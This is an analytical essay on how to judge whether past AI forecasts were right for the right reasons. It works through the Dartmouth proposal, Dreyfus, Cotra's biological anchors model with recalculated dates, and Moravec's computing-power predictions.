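Armstrong and colleagues judge two early documents this way. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (August 1955) suggested that ten people spend two months studying how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

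Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions very wrong because all the tasks were much harder than it implied. This is somewhat harsher than the wording requires, since the proposal did not define "a significant advance" and a sympathetic reader could argue that there was one. But the organisers clearly expected quick progress, and they were wrong about that.

The proposal had a great deal in its favour. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, Nathaniel Rochester had designed the IBM 701 computer, and John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were mathematicians who had worked on the nature of thought and on neural networks. Their plan divided the problem into parts, recognised that exhaustive search was inefficient and built on earlier successes. The document does not fully explain their confidence, so Armstrong and colleagues reconstruct the reasons. The organisers had often solved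 hard problems by starting with a simple model and improving it. Computers could already do mathematics that only very able people had managed before, and nobody had reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder.

A careful reader in 1955 could still have raised objections. Philosophers had long described how complicated the mind is, and the early successes of formal models might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected such machines to think had to assume that the brain wasted most of its processing. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledged that the computers of the time might be too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had.

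In 1955 nobody knew how much computation intelligence required, and Armstrong and colleagues judge the assumption in that sentence to have been neither obviously wrong nor obviously right. A modern reader who calls it an obvious blunder, because AI has for years improved largely through more computing, may be doing what Fischhoff's students did with the officers' caution. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have been close to ideal if it had admitted that some of the tasks might turn out to be hard.

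Later research on expertise helps explain the error. Experts tend to judge well when their tasks repeat and they get quick feedback. The organisers had plenty of feedback about programming computers but none about building intelligent ones. It would be unfair to fault them for not knowing that research. But their confidence rested largely on unstated judgement, so their failure was fair evidence of how reliable that judgement was, and readers had reason to discount their next forecast.

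### Dreyfus's attack on AI

Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. He argued that programs left out three things people do when they think: keep a background awareness of things they are not attending to, tell essential features from accidental ones, and tolerate ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and held that only two could be programmed. He thought important progress on the others would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the brain.

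Armstrong and colleagues think that readers in 1965 would have been justified in finding Dreyfus's claims implausible. He had no background in AI, he contradicted the people who did, and he relied mainly on his own judgement. In his favour, he knew the field's work well and much of what he wrote could be tested.

Hubert Dreyfus was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that good chess programs were a long way off. He also saw a recurring pattern in which an early success led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with being right for the right reasons, citing his understanding of the trouble that ambiguity would cause computers. They also say that he pushed his predictions too far. He wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that nothing could be done at that time to work directly towards building intelligent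 machines. By 2014, when they were writing, ordinary digital computers had beaten the best players at chess and *Jeopardy!*, and could translate most passages well enough to be understood.

### Dreyfus after 2025 and 2026

Dreyfus had identified four areas in which AI had stalled: playing games, solving problems, translating languages and recognising patterns. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of lecture slides on the report, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. Problem solving did not remain an exception. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture, as an example of a problem that needs new insight and whose solution date nobody can predict. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026.

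This progress affects some parts of the 2014 verdict and leaves others alone.

| Claim | In 2014 | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus: the optimism of 1965 will fade | Right | Right |
| Dreyfus: programs of the existing kind cannot cope with ambiguity and context | Right | Right, and the systems that do cope learned from examples |
| Dreyfus: two types of intelligent activity need a different kind of computer | Wrong about chess, doubtful elsewhere | Wrong |
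| Dartmouth: the problems will yield quickly | Wrong | Wrong |
| Dartmouth: a machine can in principle simulate any feature of intelligence | Open | Much better supported |

Someone defending Dreyfus could say that neural networks are the different kind of computer he had in mind, since their design was inspired by the brain. Wollowski points out that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, evaluates Go positions by recognising patterns, and that large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, look at patterns in sentences. Both are closer to the kind of thinking Dreyfus said programs lacked than the programs he criticised were. But both run on digital computers, so the defence replaces a claim about machines with a weaker claim about programming methods. Armstrong and colleagues reject a similar defence when they set aside Dreyfus's later statement that he had never called AI's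 achievements impossible.

Dreyfus's claim about digital computers was also open to criticism when he made it. McCarthy and colleagues had written in 1955 that if a machine can do a job, a computer can be programmed to simulate the machine. So if the brain is a machine, a large enough digital computer should be able to do what the brain does. Dreyfus could have denied that the brain is a machine in this sense, or that the simulation would ever be practical, but he needed a strong argument for either. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, accused him of concluding that no algorithm could work because he couldn't imagine how one would. Papert also found nothing but confusion in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. He wrote this decades before Deep Blue, so he was not relying on hindsight.

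Dreyfus's argument had two premises, and his successful forecast needed only the first. That premise was that programs of the kind people were writing in 1965 left out ambiguity, context and unconscious recognition. It was true, and it was enough to predict that progress would stall. The second premise was that no digital computer could ever supply these abilities, and only his failed forecast of a permanent limit needed it. The failed forecast therefore doesn't show that he was merely lucky with the successful one. His position resembles that of Klein, who knew about his appointment although he misremembered the day his secretary had told him of it.

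## Finding the assumption that decided the result

Dreyfus's good forecast and his bad one relied on different premises, so a judge can reread his argument to see which premises led to which forecast. A numerical model allows a more exact test, because the judge can correct one number at a time and recalculate the forecast date. The deciding assumption is the premise or number whose correction would change the result most.

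Ajeya Cotra's report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a good example. Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would be able to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In Daniel Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described this as making economic growth ten times faster. Her median estimate was about 2050, meaning she thought transformative AI was as likely to come before that year as after it.

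Most of her premises have held up. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, credits her with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computing power, and that companies would build enormous data centres to supply it. But it reports that current estimates for AGI run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If the earliest of these are right, her date was about twenty years late. Neither 2030 nor 2050 has arrived, so this only compares an old forecast with newer ones.

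### The parts of the model

Cotra assumed that computation is the main thing holding AI back. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, gives some reasons for this in *Grokking Bioanchors*, its guide to her report. Many methods behind modern AI had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers had more computing power, and models had improved in a regular way as they grew larger. Her model has four parts and measures computation in FLOPs, or single arithmetical operations.

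1. **Training compute needed.** How many FLOP would it take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020?
2. **Spending.** How much would someone pay for a single training run? Cotra expected a rapid increase until 2025, and then a doubling every two years up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.
3. **Price of compute.** She expected the price to halve about every two and a half years, and to level off after falling by a factor of a million.
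4. **Algorithmic progress.** Better algorithms reach the same result with less computation. She expected the amount needed to halve every two to three years, up to a limit.

Nobody had direct evidence of how much computation was needed, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount can produce general intelligence and estimated that amount in several ways, called anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes a model that runs on as much computation as a brain and has as many adjustable numbers, or parameters, as the human genome has bytes.

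She gave 65 per cent of the weight to three neural network anchors. These also start from the brain's processing power, but estimate the number of parameters and the amount of training data from how existing neural networks grow. They differ in the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. She reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

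Cotra then compared the FLOP needed with the FLOP someone could afford in each year. According to Epoch AI, the result was about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### A formula for the date

A short calculation gives nearly the same date. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms, so it combines parts 2, 3 and 4 of the model. If it grows by a factor of g each year, it will have grown by gᵗ after t years. It has crossed N orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, when gᵗ = 10ᴺ. Taking logarithms gives

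years = N ÷ log₁₀(g).

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The middle of Cotra's range was around 10³⁵, so N is 12. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the wait is 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 21.6 years. At 10.7-fold a year, it is 12 ÷ 1.029, or about 11.7 years.

Astral Codex Ten uses these two growth rates to explain what went wrong. It says Cotra expected AI to improve by a factor of 3.6 a year, while Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025 give 10.7. But putting 3.6 into the formula gives about 2042, eight years earlier than Cotra's own median, so either the formula is too crude or she used a different rate.

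### Checking the growth rates

The figure 3.6 appears twice in the retrospective. It is also Epoch AI's measurement of how many times physical compute grew each year, excluding gains from algorithms. Algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year, so the combined growth was about 10.7 times a year after rounding.

Cotra's rates multiply to growth of about 2.5 times a year, not the retrospective's 3.6. Spending that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 1.41 a year. Compute prices that halve every two and a half years add a factor of 1.32, which brings growth in physical compute to 1.87. Algorithmic progress at the middle of her range adds another factor of 1.32. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which appears to be the report card by John Crox that Astral Codex Ten relies on, also gives about 2.5 as the original growth rate in a later model built on Cotra's. The 3.6 may allow for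 the rapid rise in spending she expected before 2025, or it may be a mistake.

At 2.5 times a year, the formula gives 30 years, or a date of 2050. This matches Cotra's median partly by coincidence, because the formula omits both her early burst of spending, which would bring the date forward, and her ceilings on later growth, which would push it back. But the formula is close enough to show what each correction does.

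| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| Hers, with algorithmic progress corrected to 3.0 | 5.6 times | 16 | 2036 |
| Hers, with physical compute corrected to 3.6 | 4.8 times | 18 | 2038 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Algorithmic progress is the deciding assumption among these growth rates, but only by a small margin. Correcting it alone brings the date forward by 14 years, to 2036, and correcting physical compute alone brings it forward by 12. Astral Codex Ten says that fixing algorithmic progress would have brought the forecast very close to current estimates. That somewhat overstates the effect, since 2036 is still four years later than the date with both corrections. Part of the error in physical compute arose because Cotra did not account for companies making each training run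 longer.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, summarised the lessons of his version of Cotra's framework, in which AI gradually takes over AI research and so speeds up its own development. Astral Codex Ten reports that this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and that Crox, using Epoch AI's numbers, moved it again to 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* instead puts the date for full automation of the economy in Davidson's original model at around 2040, and Epoch AI's growth rates alone bring that forward only to late 2034. Reaching 2030 also requires a much lower estimate of the training compute needed.

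Effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, instead of the 2.5-fold Davidson had assumed. The update describes this as AI inputs growing five times faster, but the date depends on the number of orders of magnitude crossed each year. That rose from 0.40 to 1.08, which makes progress towards the goal about 2.7 times as fast.

### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was low

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), a study of programs that classify photographs. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks until each one matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, and counted the FLOP this took. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency improved by a factor of 1.68 a year.

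Cotra thought this rate was probably too fast for transformative AI. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on a narrow task with a clear score, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train transformative AI, because nobody had trained it yet. Transformative AI might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. So she lengthened the halving time to two to three years, and told readers there was a lot of room to disagree.

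If she had used the paper's rate unchanged, the formula would have given 2044, so her adjustment added about six years to the error. The other eight years, from 2044 back to the table's 2036, come from the difference between the paper's rate and the one Epoch AI measured later, so most of the error was already in the source.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) measured progress in the kind of AI that Cotra's forecast depended on. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months (a gain of 2.7 times a year), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3 to 1.8 times a year). Even the slow end of this range is faster than the image-classifier paper's rate and much faster than Cotra's. But the method cannot fully separate better algorithms from better training data, and it combines several different tests. With physical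 compute growing 3.6 times a year, the interval would put the date anywhere from 2029 to 2035.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the gap to the difficulty of the task, arguing that matching a 2012 image classifier was easy by 2019 and that researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports a related explanation, that the gain depends on the amount of compute, with larger models benefiting far more. It compared older language models, called LSTMs, with transformers, the design behind current chatbots. At the performance a transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training, a very small amount, all the improvements it tested gave a gain of only 7.9 times. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain could be about 20 times, still less than the gain from better hardware over the same period.

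This makes a small benchmark a poor guide to the most advanced AI, which Cotra could not easily have known in 2020. It also complicates the formula, which treats compute and algorithms as separate factors. If better algorithms help most when there is more compute, some of the gain comes from the two together, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The 2025 paper also found that 72 per cent of the gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the single change from LSTMs to transformers. A constant yearly rate may therefore be an average of long periods with little progress and a few large jumps.

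### What a sensitivity analysis would have found

A sensitivity analysis recalculates a result while changing its inputs, to see which ones matter. Cotra did some of this by publishing conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast, with medians of 2080 and 2040, and a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own numbers. Her best guess still gave less than a 10 per cent chance of dates as early as the ones many forecasters now favour.

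One reason is that she gave the training compute needed a wide spread of possible values, but gave compute prices and algorithmic progress essentially one path each. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that this made the model overconfident. If a key rate has only one value, the final probabilities don't reflect any uncertainty about it.

Multiplying any of the three growth rates in the formula by 1.5 has exactly the same effect on the date, so changing each input by the same proportion would not have found the weak number. A useful analysis also includes a judgment of how good the evidence for each number is. Cotra had already written, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and said that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. The algorithmic progress rate had a large effect and thin support,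 so it was the obvious one to test first.

Running the test on evidence published by 2020 would have shown that the halving time deserved more work, but it would not have suggested 2032. Besides the 16 months from image classifiers, Cotra cited halving times of 13 months for a kind of mathematical optimisation software and 13 to 36 months across six older fields of computing. Varying only the halving time from 13 to 36 months moves her date from 2042 to 2052.

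To bring the date forward to, say, 2036, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 3.0 a year, halving the compute needed for a given result every seven or eight months. That is about twice as fast as the rate for image classifiers. Evidence from six networks on one task could not rule that out, so Cotra had good reason to give early dates a probability of more than a few per cent.

The same method shows why the effective horizon, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty, turned out to matter less. She thought it could be anything from one second of experience to several years. The table below applies the formula to the middle value Epoch AI reports for each anchor.

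| Anchor | FLOP needed | Date at 2.5 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2033 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 2045 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2065 | 2037 |

Changing the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by 18 years. Moving from the short horizon to the long one delays the date by 12 years at Cotra's growth rate, but by only five at the measured rate. Fast growth therefore makes the choice of anchor matter less, which is easy to miss when testing one input at a time. The lifetime anchor is the exception, because effective compute would have passed it in about 2025 and transformative AI did not follow, which is evidence against that anchor.

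*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* ran Cotra's model with figures from a forecasting tournament. The figures came from superforecasters, people with excellent records in such contests. With their inputs, the model gave about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the median superforecaster gave 3.75 per cent when asked directly. Most of their disagreement with Cotra was evidently about the structure of the model or the anchors, so adjusting spending or prices would not have resolved it.

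### Critics and Cotra's own revisions

Soon after the report came out, the blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that the weak number, the forecast of algorithmic progress, rested on one paper about image classifiers. He mentioned this only as an aside. His main argument was that the model's complexity hid its dependence on Moore's law, because with enough growth in computing power, even re-running evolution becomes feasible. He complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts.

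Astral Codex Ten thinks the critic was wrong about Moore's law, since AI may reach the relevant level before the law breaks down, but right that one or two parameters controlled the result. This seems fair, because his general criticism identified the right kind of mistake and his aside identified the number that mattered most. But he said only that readers should trust the number less, not that it was too low.

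Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* argued for an earlier date than Cotra's, because algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed and her report gave too little weight to early dates. He had two more years of data than she did, which made this easier to judge. He said that he had collected his disagreements before seeing where they led, and would have published a later date if they had pointed that way. In December 2023 he added that even his aggressive forecast had been too slow, and that his median was now 2030 or earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejected the whole method of estimating dates from biology, also expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

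Cotra (2022) revised her own view before most of this evidence was in. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15 to 35 per cent and moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. Her main reason was that automating AI research might be transformative enough and would take a smaller model than automating all of science. She also thought it more plausible that training on short tasks would suffice. She wrote that she had put little thought into her trend lines for spending and research, and that rising investment would probably speed both up.

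In one of her corrections, she found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At her original growth rate, a tenfold error in this starting point moves the date by two and a half years, much less than an error in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress does.

Her short-range forecasts have since missed in the same direction. She now works at METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by their time horizon, meaning how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. Later that year, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisited ten more of her forecasts. She had thought that one of them, that AI would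 not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026, had failed, but on inspection the case was less clear.

### The date has not arrived

Researchers have measured the growth in effective compute, so the claim that Cotra underestimated it is fairly secure. But nobody can measure how much compute transformative AI needs until someone builds it. The 2025 update to Davidson's model lowered that requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, a larger shift than correcting the growth rates produced. The lower requirement rests on a guess that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which the update describes as hard to support with data. If the guess is right, the training requirement was the deciding assumption in Davidson's model, and algorithmic progress came second.

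Growth may also slow. According to the update, companies will probably struggle to keep increasing compute at the present rate after about 2030, when the cost approaches a trillion dollars. Suppose that effective compute grows 10.7 times a year until 2030 and then 2.5 times a year, as Cotra assumed. With her middle estimate of 12 orders of magnitude, the date slips only from 2032 to 2034. With the evolution anchor, which needs 18, it slips to 2049. In that second case Cotra's median would look excellent, even though her growth rate was wrong throughout the 2020s and her middle estimate of the training requirement was wrong by a factor of a million.

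## Testing whether a correct forecast was lucky

If transformative AI arrives in 2050, Cotra's date will have been right, but a judge will still need to check whether two large errors cancelled. In philosophers' terms, a correct forecast is safe if the same method could not easily have produced a false one. To test this, a judge can correct the forecaster's mistakes one at a time, apply the same method from other starting years, and ask whether the method would still have given a correct forecast if history had gone slightly differently.

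### Errors that cancel

Suppose that at the start of 2020 a forecaster, Clara, predicted transformative AI for late 2031, and that it arrived on time. She had assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year and needed to grow by 6.5 orders of magnitude in total. The formula used earlier for Cotra's date gives 6.5 ÷ 0.556, or 11.7 years. Suppose also that compute actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year and needed to grow by 12 orders of magnitude, which also gives 11.7 years.

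| Numbers used | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clara's own | 11.7 | Late 2031 |
| Hers, with growth corrected to 10.7 times | 6.3 | 2026 |
| Hers, with the gap corrected to 12 | 21.6 | 2041 |
| Both corrected | 11.7 | Late 2031 |

Correcting only one of Clara's two errors would make her forecast less accurate, even though correcting a mistake normally improves a forecast. She was right only because the errors happened to be the same size and cancelled out.

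We can estimate how lucky Clara was. If any forecast within two years of the actual date counts as a hit, then at her growth rate she had to assume a gap of between 5.4 and 7.6 orders of magnitude. Cotra's anchors, which range from a human lifetime to all of evolution, put the gap anywhere from 5 to 18 orders of magnitude. Only about a sixth of that range would have given Clara a hit.

But a judge should find out what Clara's numbers meant before correcting them. Perhaps her growth rate counted only physical compute, and by "the gap" she meant the extra computation that a training run would need with the algorithms of 2031. Epoch AI measured growth in physical compute at 3.6 times a year, or 6.5 orders of magnitude over 11.7 years. Better algorithms would supply the other 5.5. Then both of her figures were right, and a judge who replaced 3.6 with 10.7 would be counting the algorithmic gains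 twice. A lucky forecaster or an excellent one could have given the same two numbers, and a judge could tell which she was only from her 2020 explanation.

### Other starting years

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon made a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich about the price of raw materials. Ehrlich expected a growing population to make them scarce. Simon thought that people respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes, so that prices fall in the end. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. Adjusted for inflation, the prices fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

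Simon's admirers have treated his win in the bet with Ehrlich as proof of his theory. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods since 1900.

This was a fair test of Simon, because he had offered to let his opponent choose the materials and any end date more than a year away. Nothing in his argument favoured the 1980s over other decades. The result is weaker evidence than a hundred separate bets would be, because periods that start a year apart share nine of their ten years, and one war or oil crisis can decide the outcome in many consecutive periods. Simon was lucky to win the bet, but his larger claim, that materials get cheaper over a century or more, could still be right.

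Few AI forecasts have a century of data behind them. Someone judging one can sometimes look instead at what the forecaster predicted in other years using the same method.

### A slightly different history

Armstrong and colleagues propose a "counterfactual resiliency check", in which a judge imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the forecaster's model would still have been true. They designed it for models that extend a pattern without describing its cause. These models have few stated assumptions to challenge, and the usual test, varying their numbers, measures their robustness but not their accuracy.

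Armstrong and colleagues use a model by the economist Robin Hanson as their example. Hanson holds that humanity has gone through revolutions in brain size, hunting, farming and industry, and that their dates and speeds form a pattern that can be used to predict the next one, which he expects AI to bring. They reply that these revolutions could plausibly have come at very different times. Climate or geography might have confined early humans to a few regions. Industrialization might have started among the ancient Greeks, though it would probably have gone more slowly, or it might have started much later if Europe had lacked coal. So either the usual understanding of history is wrong, or Hanson's pattern depends on accidents much more than it seemed to.

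Moore's law holds up better under this check. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to think of anything that would reliably have broken it, provided that technological civilisation survived. Someone could argue that it also needed a free market, which would then be a hidden assumption found through the check.

Hanson's defenders could answer that if history had gone differently, the revolutions would have had other dates but might still have formed a pattern, and a forecaster living there would have extended that pattern. Armstrong and colleagues treat a failed check as a way to locate the disagreement, not as a refutation. Here the disagreement is about how much history depended on things like coal.

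To test whether a forecast that came true was lucky, a judge should imagine changes only to events after the forecast. Pritchard's account of luck holds the starting conditions fixed, and for a forecaster these are the evidence she had. Changing the date of the farming revolution would also change Hanson's data, so it would test his pattern more than his luck. The judge also needs a rule for which changes count as small, or she can pick the ones that give the verdict she wants. The safest changes are ones that nearly happened, such as a cancelled project going ahead.

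### What Moravec predicted

Moravec, the roboticist who charted the ratings of chess programs, is a good subject for all three tests because he published his calculations for decades. He estimated how much computing the human brain does, graphed how much computing a fixed sum of money would buy over time, and found the year when that sum would buy as much as the brain does. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese-language account of an interview he gave at 77, reports that the graph ran from clerks with pen and paper through mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to silicon chips.

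Moravec began his estimate for the brain with the retina, whose function scientists understood unusually well. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls calculating that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. He scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion (10¹³) operations a second for the whole brain.

People disagree about the date Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988). Yudkowsky wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Moravec predicted "strong AI", meaning AI as capable as people, for about 2010. But the sentence readers quote from the book on this point is about hardware. Moravec wrote that $10 million supercomputers would have enough computing power to match a person before 2010, and that $1,000 personal computers would have it by 2030.

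In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called the 2010 reading uncharitable and took Moravec to mean some time between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, skimmed the book and found a prediction that personal computers would be equivalent to a brain in 40 years, or 2028. He also found what seemed to be a prediction that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

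In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer asked why human-level robots were still forty years away, as they had been in 1988. Moravec replied that the curve on page 64 of *Mind Children* showed enough computing power for practical human-level AI arriving in 2030, and that his new book, *Robot*, put it at about 2025. So in 1988 he expected human-level AI in the late 2020s at the earliest, and 2010 was his date for the supercomputer. Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that Moravec might have updated a failing argument by 1998, but that would not explain the 2030 date, which was already in the 1988 book.

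| Forecast made in | Operations a second | Expected machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, built with an effort like the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
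| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2025 |

All these dates are for hardware. Moravec expected robots that matched people to take longer, and in his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* he predicted them for 2040. Atkins (1999) complained on a mailing list that Moravec had pushed his forecast for AI back by ten to thirty years in about a decade. But Atkins was comparing old dates for computers with a new date for minds, so the real delay was much smaller.

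### Testing Moravec's dates

The supercomputer forecast clearly came true. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. The forecast needed only the trend in computing costs, and that trend passes the check that Armstrong and colleagues applied to Moore's law. If Virginia Tech had bought a different computer, some other buyer would very probably have reached that speed before 2010.

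The date for personal computers did involve errors that offset each other. In *Robot*, Moravec scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by neuron count, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. This raised his estimate for the brain tenfold. In his 1988 figures, the price of computing falls by a factor of 10,000 in 20 years, or tenfold every five years, so the higher estimate alone would have moved the date from 2030 to 2035. But computing power had begun to grow faster, and Moravec (1998) put its doubling time at one year in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. At that rate a tenfold increase takes only a little over three years, so correcting the growth rate alone would have moved the date to about 2022. With both corrections he got 2025.

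These shifts are modest for a forecast made 42 years ahead. Clara's date moved by up to ten years on a forecast made only twelve years ahead, so she needed much more luck. Moravec's correction to the growth rate was also too optimistic, because the price of computing later fell more slowly than he expected.

The writer Gwern Branwen points out a larger mismatch in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list written when a journalist secured an interview with Moravec. Moravec counted the computation needed to run a brain, while modern developers use enormous amounts of it to train a system before anyone can run it. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the training of GPT-3 as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. The humanlike computer that Moravec described in 1988 would have needed about a thousand years to perform that many.

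Training GPT-3 in three months would take a machine about 4,000 times as fast as Moravec's $1,000 personal computer, and at the 1988 rate of progress the price of such a machine would have taken another 18 years to fall to $1,000. But the same essay puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, or 5,000 times the price of Moravec's computer. At the same rate of progress, spending that much more makes a machine of a given speed available slightly more than 18 years earlier. The comparison is rough, because the $5 million paid for the use of machines and not their purchase, and GPT-3 was far from human level. Still, it suggests that Moravec left out two large factors, the computation for training and companies' willingness to pay for it, and that they roughly cancel.

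Moravec partly accounted for this cost. Carl Shulman, a researcher who defended him in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, notes that Moravec expected AI to take far more computation than one human lifetime's worth. On this reading, Moravec was waiting for machines as powerful as a brain to become cheap enough for many researchers to experiment with. That makes the match between the two omitted factors less of a coincidence, but he did not foresee single training runs costing millions of dollars.

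He had used the same method in two earlier forecasts, and both predicted dates passed without human-level AI. He made the first, in 1974, conditional on an Apollo-scale project and the second, later in the decade, on a weapons-laboratory effort, but neither happened. He got the price of computing broadly right, but governments cut spending. AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and only $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so their computers stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades. Anyone who knew this in 1988 would have been right to trust his hardware dates and doubt any date that depended on someone paying for the hardware.

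Nobody can yet check Moravec's forecast of human-level AI, but its dates now look ordinary. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2027. Moravec told an interviewer in 2026 that the world was broadly on the track he had predicted.

### Yudkowsky's objection

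Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that Moravec's reasoning was bad regardless of when AI arrives. In his post, written as a dialogue, a character called Eliezer tells Moravec that strong AI might really arrive in 2010, because a date with a "completely broken justification" can still be right.

The objection to Moravec's forecast is that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about algorithms and thought, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Moravec graphed only the first. Ignorance of either of the others is enough to make the forecast unreliable, however careful the graph.

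Yudkowsky supports this with a comparison to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to appear once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy so differently from brains that matching the brain's wattage is no sign of matching its abilities. He thinks they also use computation very differently, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

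In the dialogue, Moravec answers that even an error of three orders of magnitude would move his date by only ten years. Another character proposes very wide bounds on the computing power needed. Eliezer replies that such a wide range is more likely to contain the right answer by coincidence.

The conversation never took place. Yudkowsky labels some of the lines "Imaginary Moravec", and the character gives a date for AI that the real Moravec did not. But Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on the date. The real Moravec also had to infer that powerful computers would lead to intelligent ones, and anyone judging his forecast needs to know whether he had a good reason to think so.

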